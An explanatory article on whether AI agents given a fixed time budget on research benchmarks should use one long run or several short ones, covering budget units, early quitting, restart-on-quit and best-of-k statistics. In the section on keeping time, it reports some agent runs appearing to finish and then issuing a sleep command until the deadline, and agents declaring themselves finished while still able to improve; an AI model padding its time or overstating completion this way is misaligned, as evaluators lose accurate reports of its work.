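# Many short AI agent runs or one long run: dividing a fixed time budget on research tasks

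## The choice between one long run and several short ones

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and write files, run programs and see the results. When someone gives an agent a research task and a fixed amount of time, the agent can spend all of it on one attempt, or divide it among several shorter attempts, each started from scratch, and submit the best. The two approaches can produce very different scores.

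### An agent at work on a scored task

In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the smallest image classifier that reaches a target accuracy on CIFAR, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. An agent reads the instructions, writes a script that trains a small neural network, runs it, and gets back an accuracy and a size. It may then make the layers narrower, try another family of network, or alter the training settings, and it runs the script again to see how the results change. Over a long session, it can test hundreds of candidates this way.

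The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a well-known version of this loop. Fortune (2026) reported that his "autoresearch" agent ran 700 experiments over two days on training a small language model and found 20 changes that shortened the training time.

Tests of agents surround the agent's loop with some fixed parts. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds each task from an instruction, an environment with working but mediocre code, a verifier that produces the final score, a human-written reference solution that the agent never sees, and a limit on clock time. The verifier is a scorer, the program or test that grades a submitted solution. Research tasks often have a continuous score, while simpler tests are pass or fail. For tasks about speed, *AutoLab* scores the original code at 0 and the human reference at 0.5, and equal speedup factors add equal amounts to the score. If the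 original program takes 100 seconds and the reference takes 10, a solution that takes 10 seconds scores 0.5 and one that takes 1 second scores 1.

Benchmarks differ a good deal in how much an agent can learn about its score while it works. In *EdgeBench* (ByteDance, 2026), the agent can submit its work to a separate judge program, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) gives the agent a tool that checks whether a submission is valid but does not reveal the score, so the agent has to estimate the score itself.

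Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* that only the best solution matters on tasks like these. The user wants the fastest program or the finished proof. Earlier failed versions take time but do not lower the score.

The harness, often called a "scaffold" or "scaffolding", is the software around the model. It gives the model its tools, passes on feedback, enforces the time limit, and can restart the agent. People make many of the choices in setting it up. *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, describes first adjusting the harness to give the agent the best chance on its tasks, then setting a budget of clock time and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Agents often declare themselves finished early, and some harnesses accept this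 while others prompt them to continue.

As an agent works, it builds up a workspace and a context. The workspace is the files it has produced, such as code, trained models and notes. The context is the conversation history that the model reads at each step, including its earlier reasoning, its commands and their results. Models can read only a limited amount at once, so in a long session the harness compresses the older history but leaves the files unchanged. A harness can therefore also clear the context and keep the workspace, which is useful.

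### Eight hours, divided three ways

A run is one continuous session of an agent working on a task from a fresh start. The total budget is the time or compute that all runs on the task may use together. A split divides this budget equally among *k* independent runs, and best-of-*k* means keeping the highest-scoring result from those runs.

Suppose the total budget is eight hours, which according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) is the longest clock time on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks from METR. The agent could spend it as

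- one 8-hour run,
- four 2-hour runs, or
- sixteen 30-minute runs.

On the classifier task, the agent spends the 8-hour run on one continuous attempt and produces one final classifier. With four 2-hour runs, it starts each run with only the instructions, never sees its work from the other runs, and produces four classifiers, three of which are discarded.

Write *S*(*t*) for the best score that a run has reached after time *t*. Two runs of the same model on the same task rarely go the same way, because the model picks its words partly at random, so the comparison has to be between averages over many repetitions. For a total budget *T* it sets

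$$\mathbb{E}[S(T)] \quad \text{against} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(S_1(T/k), \dots, S_k(T/k)\big)\big],$$

that is, the expected score of one full-length run against the expected best of *k* runs that each get a *k*-th of the time. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Infrathon*, use exactly this design with *k* equal to 2 and 4. The ByteDance team sets one 12-hour run against six runs of two hours.

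The right-hand side is a maximum, so the comparison is between one 8-hour run and the best of four 2-hour runs. A typical 2-hour run is unlikely to beat the 8-hour run and may do much worse, but the best of the four can still do better.

### Side by side or one after another

Independent runs share nothing, so their order makes no difference to the result. Four machines can do the four 2-hour runs side by side and finish after two hours. One machine can do them in turn, with an empty workspace and an empty context at each start, and finish after eight. Each run has the same chances in both cases, and so does the best of the four. Sixteen machines would need only half an hour for the sixteen 30-minute runs. The machine time comes to eight hours in every case; only the wait and the number of machines differ. (The runs do need a machine each. Four agents that compete for one graphics processor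 slow each other down, and then they are no longer getting two full hours.)

The 8-hour run can't be split across machines to shorten the wait, because its hours have to happen in order. Extra hardware may still speed up the experiments within it.

Since the order does not matter, what looks like a single session can also be a split. Joel Becker, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher…*, describes a scaffold that makes a number of independent attempts in sequence and keeps the highest-scoring solution. This works on RE-Bench because the agent can usually see its score as it goes. An eight-hour session with sixteen fresh starts would look like one long run, but it counts as sixteen runs by the definition above.

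Sessions that build on one another differ from independent runs. Suppose an agent works on the classifier task in four consecutive 2-hour sessions, each opening the folder that the previous one left behind. The third session can then shrink the network that the second one found, so the order matters and the four cannot run at the same time. Cai and colleagues describe an agent's state as a pair (*W*, *C*), workspace and context. An independent run starts from (∅, ∅), with both empty, while a run that continues keeps (*W*, *C*). A session that inherits the files but not the conversation starts from (*W*, ∅), which makes it partly like a long run and partly like an independent one.

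Agents that work at the same time can also lose their independence. Wang and colleagues run teams whose members post notes to a common forum. Ten agents that read each other's notes do not make ten independent attempts at the task, and Wang and colleagues count such a team as a single sample.

### What a long run has and short runs lack, and the reverse

A long run can build on its own work. By the sixth hour, the agent has a working script, a record of which changes failed, and some idea of where the remaining error comes from. An agent starting a new run has to rebuild all of that.

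Total setup time grows quickly as the budget is split into more runs. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the agent needs 20 minutes to read the task and get a first classifier to train. One 8-hour run does this once and has seven hours and 40 minutes left for improvement. Four 2-hour runs do it four times, which leaves six hours and 40 minutes in total. Sixteen 30-minute runs spend five hours and 20 minutes on setup, and each has ten minutes left for improvement. If a good candidate takes 40 minutes to train, a 30-minute run ends before the candidate can be scored.

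However, several short runs give more chances to find a good approach. Suppose only one run in four starts with a family of networks that suits the task, and agents mostly refine their first choice instead of switching. The 8-hour run then has a 25% chance of starting with a suitable family. With four short runs, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%.

Cai and colleagues describe a single run with the whole budget as pure exploitation, since the agent may settle early on one idea and spend the rest of its time on small refinements. They call best-of-*k* pure exploration. It samples a wider range of ideas, but each run stays shallow and the work done in the losing runs is wasted.

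Neither set of invented numbers settles the choice, because an experiment would have to measure how long an agent takes to get started, how much its runs differ, and how long a single run keeps improving. Both sets also assume that someone can tell which finished result is best. This is easy with a reliable scorer, but many real research problems don't have one.

### Why the split matters for measuring research ability

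Developers and outside testers use scores on such tasks to judge how much AI research a model could do without people. Chan and colleagues, for instance, propose their benchmark as a measure for the safety policies that set out how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will handle dangerous capabilities. But a benchmark score applies only to a particular time limit and number of attempts, and dividing the time differently can change which model looks stronger.

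Another invented example shows how the split can change which model wins. Model A always reaches 40 points in half an hour and climbs to 70 by the end of eight hours. Model B is equally likely to score anywhere from 20 to 60 points in half an hour, and it doesn't improve after that. With one 8-hour run each, A scores 70 and B averages 40. With sixteen 30-minute runs each, B's best result averages about 58, while A's is still 40. A tester who reported only one of these splits would rank the models correctly for that split but could easily mislead readers about the other. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-Horizon Scaling* that the best split also differs between real agents.

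Becker makes a related complaint about benchmarks in general, that scores often understate what models can do because the models are not allowed enough labour. He considers the labour adequate if the model can keep using tokens until its performance levels off or, where cost matters, until it has spent more than a human would on the same task. That labour can go into extra attempts or extra hours.

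If a model does better with one long run than with many short ones, people also take this as a sign that it can make use of a long stretch of work, and they take the opposite result as a sign that it can't. The ByteDance team gives a good reason for this reading. A longer run contains more tries, so its best-so-far score can keep rising over twelve hours by luck alone, even if the agent isn't learning from its experience. Independent runs with the same total budget show how much luck and repetition can achieve. If the continuous run does better than that, something must have carried over from its earlier hours.

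Conversely, a win for short runs is weaker evidence that an agent cannot work for long. Model B's flat curve might mean that the model cannot build on its own results. It might equally mean that the model stopped after 40 minutes and the harness allowed it to, in which case its performance over the other seven hours is untested.

### The benchmarks

Six collections of tasks supply most of the evidence:

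- RE-Bench consists of seven machine learning research-engineering environments, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page describes them, on which METR compared agents with human experts under budgets of up to eight hours.
- MLE-bench, from OpenAI, contains 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site for data science contests, and allows up to 24 hours per run; the headline figure is the share of attempts that would have earned a medal.
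- AutoLab has 36 tasks in which the agent improves working but weak code, from puzzles with a 2-hour limit to language model development with 12 hours.
- FrontierSWE has 34 software engineering tasks with up to 20 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page, and its makers run every model five times per task.
- EdgeBench covers 134 tasks, from scientific problems and software to formal mathematics and games, with at least 12 hours of work on each.
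- Infrathon has 25 tasks about the software that trains and serves AI models, with 12 or 24 hours per run.

The length of a "short" run varies by benchmark. When Hu and colleagues divide a 24-hour Infrathon budget into four runs, each lasts six hours, which is most of the longest budget on RE-Bench.

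## What counts as an equal budget

An 8-hour run and four 2-hour runs use the same number of machine hours, but they can differ in how long the user waits, how many tokens the model generates, how much they cost, and how many of the allowed hours the agent actually works. Which approach does better can depend on which of these the tester holds equal.

### Hours, tokens and money

Elapsed time is the wait from the start of the first run to the end of the last. It matters most to someone with a deadline, and it favours splits whose runs go side by side. As a measure of effort it is crude. For an agent that uses tools, *Timely Machine* (2026) gives the total as

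$$t_{\text{all}} = \sum_i \big(t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)} + t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)}\big),$$

the time the model spends generating text at each step *i* plus the time its tools take to respond. An agent that waits an hour for a network to train generates almost no tokens in that hour. Hu and colleagues count such waits against the budget, along with waits for the scorer, and these can be long: on a geophysics task that Wang and colleagues used, a single evaluation can take up to six hours.

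Agent-hours are the total length of all the runs, regardless of how much hardware each one has. GPU-hours count the time reserved on graphics processors (GPUs), which train and run models. On one Infrathon task, Hu and colleagues give the agent one GPU and the judge program seven, so a 24-hour run reserves 192 GPU-hours, of which the agent can use 24. Neither figure includes the provider's GPUs that run the language model.

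Tokens come closer to measuring the model's own work. *BAGEN* (2026) treats tokens as an agent's internal budget, and the money, time and other resources its actions commit as its external budget. But token counts can be incomplete (those on Infrathon leave out hidden reasoning), and more activity doesn't always mean more progress. On one Infrathon task to speed up a training computation, GLM 5.3 Flash took 1,715 actions and Qwen 3.8 Flash took 884, yet Qwen's program ran two and a half times as fast.

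A dollar budget can cover all of this in one figure, if the prices are agreed. In an invented example, the 8-hour run on the classifier task costs only $10 in tokens, because the agent spends most of the day waiting for networks to train. A 2-hour run costs $5, because the agent uses most of its tokens reading the task and writing the first scripts. The long run scores 60. Four short runs use the same number of agent-hours, and the best of them averages 63, so the short runs do better on that measure. But $10 pays for only two short runs, and the best of two averages 57, so the long run does better at equal cost.

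The unit of cost also changed the result when Wang and colleagues compared a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran Qwen on their own GPUs. Priced by its share of GPU time, a 12-hour Qwen run cost $18.16 on most tasks, whatever the agent did. At list token prices, a run cost between $4 and $29. For the price of five Sol runs, the best arrangement of Qwen agents matched or beat Sol on four of eight tasks with GPU pricing and on six of eight with token pricing. Token pricing also makes teams of Qwen agents look worse compared with Qwen agents working alone, because agents in a team use up to 2.2 times as many tokens.

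An equal time limit does not equalise cost either. Xu and colleagues ran Kimi K2.6 on the same 25 AutoLab tasks in different harnesses, and the average run cost $0.40 in one and $2.05 in another. The more expensive harness pushed the agent to keep improving its code, and the mean score was 0.64 there and 0.21 in the cheaper one. Becker argues that, for economic decisions, it is often better to compare agents with people by the full cost of each than by the number of attempts or the time taken.

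Someone who wants to know whether AI research is getting cheaper needs to measure the budget in dollars. Hours are the natural unit for testing whether an agent can use a long stretch of time, but then it matters whether the agent kept working the whole time.

### Declared time and working time

Declared time is the time a run is allowed, and working time is the time it uses before it ends. The two can differ greatly. Becker reports that on PostTrainBench, where agents get 10 hours to train a language model further, several models stopped after two to four hours on average.

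Agents leave money unspent too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents twice on the research question of an unpublished paper, with six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls and separate credit for GPUs. The agents could see their spending, and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. Both runs ended with less than half the $3,000 spent and hours remaining, although the papers the agents wrote did not meet the agents' own standard.

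The most detailed figures come from Zheng and colleagues. They ran seven models three times on each of AutoLab's 36 tasks, all in the same harness, and kept the 665 runs with complete records. They also took 1,517 public runs of nine models on 34 tasks from FrontierSWE. Only 724 of those include every grade and its time, and most of the FrontierSWE results use only these.

On AutoLab, the agent ended 65.6% of runs itself, after a median of 32% of the declared time. On FrontierSWE, 77.4% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit, after a median of 53% of that time. FrontierSWE does not record why a run ended, but nearly all the runs that ended early did so shortly after a graded submission. In a typical AutoLab run, GLM-5.2 uses all of its time, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro use 21%.

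Zheng and colleagues studied when agents stop by comparing runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget. The current score did not predict which run would stop next, but how recently the agent had submitted work did, whether or not that work was an improvement. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop was a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other submissions in the same runs.

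The final messages on AutoLab are consistent with this. The agent claimed to be finished in 87% of the stops and mentioned time in only 3%. About 11% of the stops were hardly decisions to stop. In these, the agent announced its next step and then ended its turn, wrote out a command as plain text instead of running it, or waited for approval when there was no user to give it.

These runs could still have improved. Zheng and colleagues matched each stopped run with runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score when it stopped but kept working. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

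### Restarting when the agent quits

A harness can use the unused time by starting a new run whenever the agent quits, until the declared time runs out, and keeping the best result. This method, called restart-on-quit, produces independent runs, as a split does, but the agent decides when each one ends.

Zheng and colleagues tested the rule by replaying recorded runs, without running any new agents. Both benchmarks grade intermediate submissions, so the records show the score each run had reached at any moment. The researchers could therefore simulate stopping a run early by taking its best score up to that point, and simulate a restart by switching to another recorded run of the same model on the same task.

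Suppose a task has a 2-hour limit and three recorded runs. Run A ended after 40 minutes with 50 points, run B ended after 60 minutes with 65, and run C lasted the full two hours. The replay takes all of A, then all of B, then the first 20 minutes of C, when C had 30 points. Restart-on-quit scores 65, the best of the three, compared with 50 for run A alone. The replay repeats this for every order of the three runs and averages the results.

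At equal declared time, restart-on-quit scored 4.4 points more than a single run on AutoLab and 3.5 more on FrontierSWE. To get this gain, the rule has to keep the best submission. When the replay returned the last attempt's final result instead, restarting scored about 8 points less than a single run.

The whole of this gain goes with extra work. Restarting raised the average working time from about 0.60 to 0.86 of the declared time on AutoLab, and from about 0.66 to 0.86 on FrontierSWE. Models that left the most time unused gained the most: on AutoLab, GPT-5.5 gained 13.4 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7.3. (Restarting a run because its score has stalled is a different rule, and it did worse.)

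A single run can't be compared with restart-on-quit at equal working time, because it has already stopped. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared restart-on-quit with splits, cutting the runs at the length that made the average working times match. Restart-on-quit led the best of these splits by 0.8 points on AutoLab (95% interval −0.6 to 2.7), which is no longer a clear advantage. It still led by 9.6 points on FrontierSWE.

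The difference probably comes from how much cutting a run short lowers the score. At equal declared time, two half-length runs beat one full run by 2.5 points on AutoLab and lost to it by 7.3 on FrontierSWE. Restart-on-quit doesn't interrupt an agent that is still working, so it keeps the long runs that do well on FrontierSWE and still uses the time left when an agent quits early.

### Persistence and progress

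Early stopping also distorts the usual picture of how scores grow with time. A benchmark's curve of average score against declared time flattens towards the end, and it is tempting to read this as agents running out of ideas. But a run that has ended contributes a flat line. At any time *t*, the slope of the average curve is

$$\text{slope}(t) = S(t) \times g(t),$$

where *S*(*t*) is here the share of runs still working (persistence) and *g*(*t*) is the average rate at which those runs are improving (progress).

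Zheng and colleagues compared an early stretch of the AutoLab budget, from 10% to 35%, with a late one, from 60% to the end. The slope fell from 79.7 to 9.1 points per budget, a factor of about 8.8. The share of runs still working fell from 0.81 to 0.44, a factor of 1.8, and the progress of those runs fell from 98.3 to 20.5, a factor of 4.8. Since the two factors multiply, their logarithms add up, and persistence accounts for

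$$\frac{\ln(0.81/0.44)}{\ln(79.7/9.1)} \approx 28\%$$

of the flattening. Most of the slowdown is therefore real, in the sense that agents still at work improve more slowly. More than a quarter of it comes from runs that have ended.

The two factors rank models very differently. Here are the AutoLab results of Zheng and colleagues, with each model's gain after the first 5% of the budget divided first by declared time and then by working time:

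| Model | Median share of time used | Points per budget of declared time (rank) | Points per budget of working time (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 51.9 (1) | 64.7 (5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 51.2 (2) | 59.9 (6) |
| Kimi K2.7 | 68% | 49.1 (3) | 71.5 (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 46.4 (4) | 78.6 (3) |
| LongCat-2.0 | 99% | 43.5 (5) | 59.6 (7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 41.6 (6) | 122.8 (1) |
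| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 32.3 (7) | 118.6 (2) |

The last column favours models that quit early, because improvements come fastest early in a run. Zheng and colleagues therefore also compared all seven models between 5% and 20% of the budget, when most runs of every model were still going. Gemini 3.1 Pro still came first and GPT-5.5 third, so early quitting does not explain most of the reversal.

Restart-on-quit can also change how two models compare. With single runs, Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 9.2 points on AutoLab. With restart-on-quit, GPT-5.5 led by 3.4 points, though the interval is too wide to settle the order. The ranking hardly changed on FrontierSWE. Infrathon's harness instead prevents agents from stopping early.

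### Set-up costs and midpoint scores

Every restart repeats the set-up, which uses tokens as well as time. The replay captures part of this, because each recorded run begins with the agent reading the task and getting something to work. It doesn't count launching the restart or the scorer's time, which makes restarts look somewhat better than they are. The limited data has the opposite effect, because the replay has at most three recorded runs to draw on and any time left after them is unused.

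On some tasks, set-up is most of the work. In one of the GPU programming tasks that Wang and colleagues used, agents produce no valid program until several hours in, so 2-hour runs would probably all score zero.

Another mistake is to treat the midpoint of a long run as if it were a short run. This lets researchers get 6-hour scores from 12-hour runs without running anything else. Wang and colleagues did this on a task about labelling the nodes of a network. Their 101 runs averaged 52.0 points at hour six and 52.7 at hour twelve, while the better of two runs at hour six averaged 57.6, so two short runs appear to beat one long run by 4.9 points. But every agent had been told not to stop for 12 hours, and as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, "An agent told it had only 6 hours might pace itself differently." It might skip slow experiments and polish its best result sooner. If so, the midpoint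 scores understate what real 6-hour runs would achieve, and the case for splitting is stronger than these scores suggest. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by starting separate short runs.

The replay on AutoLab and FrontierSWE uses the same shortcut whenever it cuts a run off. Zheng and colleagues respond that agents rarely check the clock, and did so in only 10% of AutoLab runs. This reduces the concern, but an agent can plan around the time limit in its instructions without checking the clock.

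### Whether agents can keep time

How much pacing matters depends on how agents respond to a stated duration. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. It removed the benchmarks' own time limits and told agents to work for a full *N* minutes or hours. Each agent did each task three times from scratch, with a different stated duration each time. The longest was typically 16 times the shortest.

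OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, compared with 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Astra worked 12.1 times longer, Sol 5.0 times and Fable 1.9 times. Swapping the harnesses of Astra and Fable left most of the gap between them, so the gap comes mainly from the models.

On closed tasks, Fable takes about as long as the task needs. On open-ended work, such as optimisation or building software, the requested time matters much more. We estimate from a fit that requesting 16 times as long leads to roughly 8 times more work, against 1.6 times on the other tasks. In one programming contest, Fable stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when the requests were for 10, 40 and 150. Research tasks are mostly open-ended, so a midpoint reading is risky for Fable as well as for Astra. The evidence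 for very long runs is thin, since only four of the 222 tasks had requests above 8.3 hours.

Following a stated duration is a separate skill from predicting how long a task will take. All three models mostly overestimated when asked for a forecast before starting, and Sol's forecasts were off by a typical factor of 3.8. Estimating the duration afterward was much easier, as long as the record of the run contained timestamps. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the timestamps and other clues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4.

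Defining a budget therefore includes specifying how much clock information the harness gives the agent. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) varies this information in timed negotiations. Some agents learn only the total limit at the start, while others also see the remaining seconds at every turn. Without a clock, agents can stop too early or run out of time. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted work after very little exploration, while DeepSeek V4 Pro frequently ran out of time without submitting anything.

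Even working time can overstate how much work an agent did. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 Astra runs that ended on time on practical tasks. In 11, the agent was still improving its result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was re-checking earlier work, which may have had some value. In the other 14, it appeared to finish and then issued a command to sleep until the time was up. The longest request produced a higher score than the shortest on only about a quarter of all tasks, though many of the tasks were short questions with nothing left to improve.

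## The gain from taking the best of several runs

The best of several runs beats the average run by more when the runs' scores vary more. If all four 2-hour runs score 50, the best also scores 50.

### Estimating the expected best

Let *X* be the score of one run of a fixed length, on a task with a continuous score, and let *μ* be its average. For *k* independent runs of that length, the expected best is

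$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X_1, \dots, X_k)\big],$$

and the gain from variance is the amount by which this exceeds *μ*. (With pass-or-fail scores, the expected best equals pass@k, the chance that at least one run succeeds, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.)

Running many separate groups of ten to find the expected best of ten would be very expensive. Wang and colleagues instead record one pool of *L* runs, take every possible group of *k* runs from it, and average the groups' best scores. There is no need to list the groups. With the scores sorted as *v*₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ *v*₍L₎, the score *v*₍i₎ is the best of a group when the other *k* − 1 members all come from the *i* − 1 runs below it. Counting those groups gives

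$$\sum_{i=k}^{L} v_{(i)} \, \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{L}{k}}.$$

Their example has five runs, with scores of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The average run scores 5.4. Of the ten possible pairs, 9 is the better score in four, 7 in three, 5 in two and 4 in one, so the expected best of two is

$$\frac{4 \times 9 + 3 \times 7 + 2 \times 5 + 1 \times 4}{10} = 7.1.$$

The same calculation gives 8.0 for three runs, 8.6 for four and 9 for all five. The second run adds 1.7 points and the fifth adds 0.4.

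Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, use this formula to train models and prove that it is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average over many pools. Any *k* runs from the pool are themselves *k* independent runs, so each group of *k* gives an unbiased estimate, and so does the average over groups. The pool has to contain at least *k* runs.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. When *k* equals the size of the pool, the estimate is the highest score in the pool, so one lucky run can change it a lot. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, studied this problem in cases where researchers train a model many times with different settings and report the best result. They compared the formula above with an older one that allows the same run to appear more than once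 in a group. For the five runs in the example, the older formula gives 8.2 for the best of five instead of 9. It is biased downwards, but it varies less from pool to pool. When Dodge and colleagues used pools of 15 to 30 training runs to decide which of two text classifiers was better, they chose the wrong one more often with the unbiased formula. A best-of-*k* figure is more reliable when the pool is much larger than *k*.

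Noise in the scorer can also look like a gain from variance. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) covers candidates that succeed on some test attempts and fail on others. Even if all the candidates are equally good, the estimated best of *K* rises with *K* because a larger group is more likely to include one that got lucky in testing. The paper's remedy is to simulate pools of equally good candidates, apply the same estimator to them, and use the resulting curve as a baseline.

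### The normal model

For two runs, there is an exact formula that holds for any distribution of scores. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X_1, X_2)\big] = \mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X_1 - X_2|.$$

In the five-run example, the ten pairs differ by 3.4 points on average, and half of that is the gain of 1.7.

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The difference between two runs is then also normal, with standard deviation √2 *σ*, and its average size is 2*σ*/√π. Half of this is *σ*/√π, or about 0.564*σ*.

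For more than two runs, write each score as *μ* + *σZ*, where *Z* is a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Rescaling does not change which run is best, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X_1, \dots, X_k)\big] = \mu + \sigma a_k, \qquad a_k = k \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{k-1}\, dz.$$

Here *a*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* standard normal variables, *φ* is the bell curve, and *Φ*(*z*) is the chance that one variable falls below *z*. The integral follows from the fact that all *k* variables fall below *z* with probability *Φ*(*z*)ᵏ. It has no closed form for general *k*, but computers can evaluate it easily, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* provides a table of exact values. Some of them appear here next to a common shortcut, √(2 ln *k*):

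| Runs (*k*) | Exact *a*ₖ | √(2 ln *k*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.564 | 1.177 |
| 4 | 1.029 | 1.665 |
| 8 | 1.424 | 2.039 |
| 16 | 1.766 | 2.355 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 3.035 |

The shortcut shows how the gain grows when *k* is very large, but it is more than twice the true value for two runs and still a third too high for sixteen. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* calls it "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples", and most ways of splitting a day of agent time involve small samples. Wang and colleagues use the shortcut to explain their results but compute their curves with the exact values.

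### When a longer run is worth its time

Suppose a total budget *T* pays for either one long run or *k* short ones. The long run's expected score is its mean. Its spread has no effect, because there is no second long run to choose from. The long run therefore wins if

$$\mu_T - \mu_{T/k} > a_k\, \sigma_{T/k}.$$

A long run does better only if the extra time raises the mean score by more than the short runs gain from variance. If 2-hour runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, an 8-hour run beats the best of four only if it averages at least 10.3 points more than a 2-hour run. To beat the best of sixteen 30-minute runs with the same standard deviation, it has to average 17.7 points more than a 30-minute run.

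Wang and colleagues' scores on Graph Node Classification, a network-labelling task, can be used to test the rule. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.0 points at six hours, with a standard deviation of 10.5. The normal model predicts that the better of two such runs will gain 0.564 × 10.5 = 5.9 points and average 57.9. In the recorded runs, the better of two averaged 57.6. The shortcut would have predicted 64.4. To match the better of two 6-hour runs, a 12-hour run would have needed to average about 5.9 points more than a single 6-hour run. It averaged 52.7, only 0.7 points more.

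Two short runs clearly do better than one long run on this task, although the 6-hour scores are midpoint readings from 12-hour runs. Wang and colleagues also varied run length only on this task. Early quitting is unlikely to explain the flat scores in the second half of the runs, because their harness restarted any session that ended early and prompted the agent to keep improving its solution.

With a larger budget, the long runs get a gain from variance too. If the budget pays for *N* long runs or *kN* short ones, the long runs win if

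$$\mu_{\text{long}} + \sigma_{\text{long}}\, a_N > \mu_{\text{short}} + \sigma_{\text{short}}\, a_{kN}.$$

When the spreads are equal, the mean has to rise by *σ*(*a*ₖₙ − *a*ₙ) for the longer runs to do as well as the shorter ones, and this requirement shrinks as the budget grows. Doubling the length of a run has to add 0.56*σ* to the mean if the choice is between one long run and two short ones, but only 0.34*σ* if it is between eight long runs and sixteen short ones.

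A change in spread can matter as much as a change in the mean. On the network task, 120 agent-hours pay for ten 12-hour runs or twenty 6-hour runs. If both lengths had the same spread, the 12-hour runs would need to average about 3.4 points more. But in the main pool of 12-hour runs the standard deviation was 11.8, compared with 10.5 at six hours, and this reduces the required rise to about 1.5 points. The short runs still did better, with an expected best of 71.4 against 69.1. Their lead was less than half of the 4.9 points by which two short runs beat one long run. (This comparison is approximate, because the main pool has a slightly lower mean, 52.1, than the runs behind the 6-hour scores.)

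### Why each extra run adds less

Going from one run to two adds 0.56*σ*, from two to four 0.47*σ*, from four to eight 0.39*σ*, and from eight to sixteen 0.34*σ*. With logarithmic returns, every doubling would add the same amount, so the normal model's returns are slightly worse than logarithmic.

Logarithmic growth is also the most that a much wider class of distributions allows. For any positive number *λ*, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, and the largest of *k* positive numbers is at most their sum. Therefore

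$$e^{\lambda \mathbb{E}[\max X_i]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \max X_i}\big] \le k\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big],$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max X_i] \le \frac{\ln k + \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}]}{\lambda}.$$

The bound grows only as ln *k* if the average on the right-hand side is finite, which it is for any score with an upper limit. Faster growth requires a heavy upper tail, where a rare run scores many times higher than a typical one. This is conceivable on tasks with no maximum score, such as making a program as fast as possible.

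The measured gains flatten in the same way. Across the 12 tasks that Wang and colleagues used, 20 Qwen runs achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100 runs, compared with 74% under the normal model.

Adding runs can keep raising the best score for a long time, even as each run adds less. Becker recalls that scores on RE-Bench kept rising as METR's researchers collected more data, although they had expected the scores to level off with more runs and saw perhaps a hint of this between 12 and 20 runs. A single run's score did typically level off, even when plotted against the logarithm of time.

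Because *a*ₖ grows so slowly, a long run can do worse on average than the best of two runs half as long, but better than the best of sixteen runs one-sixteenth as long. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of a run's length adds 0.5*σ* to its mean and leaves the spread unchanged. An 8-hour run then averages 0.5*σ* more than a single 4-hour run, slightly less than the 0.56*σ* gained by taking the best of two 4-hour runs. But 8 hours is four doublings of 30 minutes, so the 8-hour run averages 2*σ* more than a single 30-minute run, while taking the best of sixteen 30-minute runs gains only 1.77*σ*. Comparing one run with two half-length runs would therefore reveal little about how sixteen very short runs would do.

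### Consistent and inconsistent models

The expected gain is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so a model that scores about the same every time gains little from repetition. On the network task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 83.0 points with one 12-hour run and 84.6 with the best of five. If scores are normally distributed, that gain of 1.6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4. Qwen's standard deviation is 11.8, which corresponds to an expected gain of almost 14 points from five runs.

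The break-even point differs just as much between the models. If shorter runs had these same spreads, an 8-hour Sol run would need to average 1.4 points more than a 2-hour run to beat the best of four 2-hour runs, while an 8-hour Qwen run would need to average 12 points more. If working longer added five points for both models, the long run would therefore be better for Sol and the four short runs would be better for Qwen.

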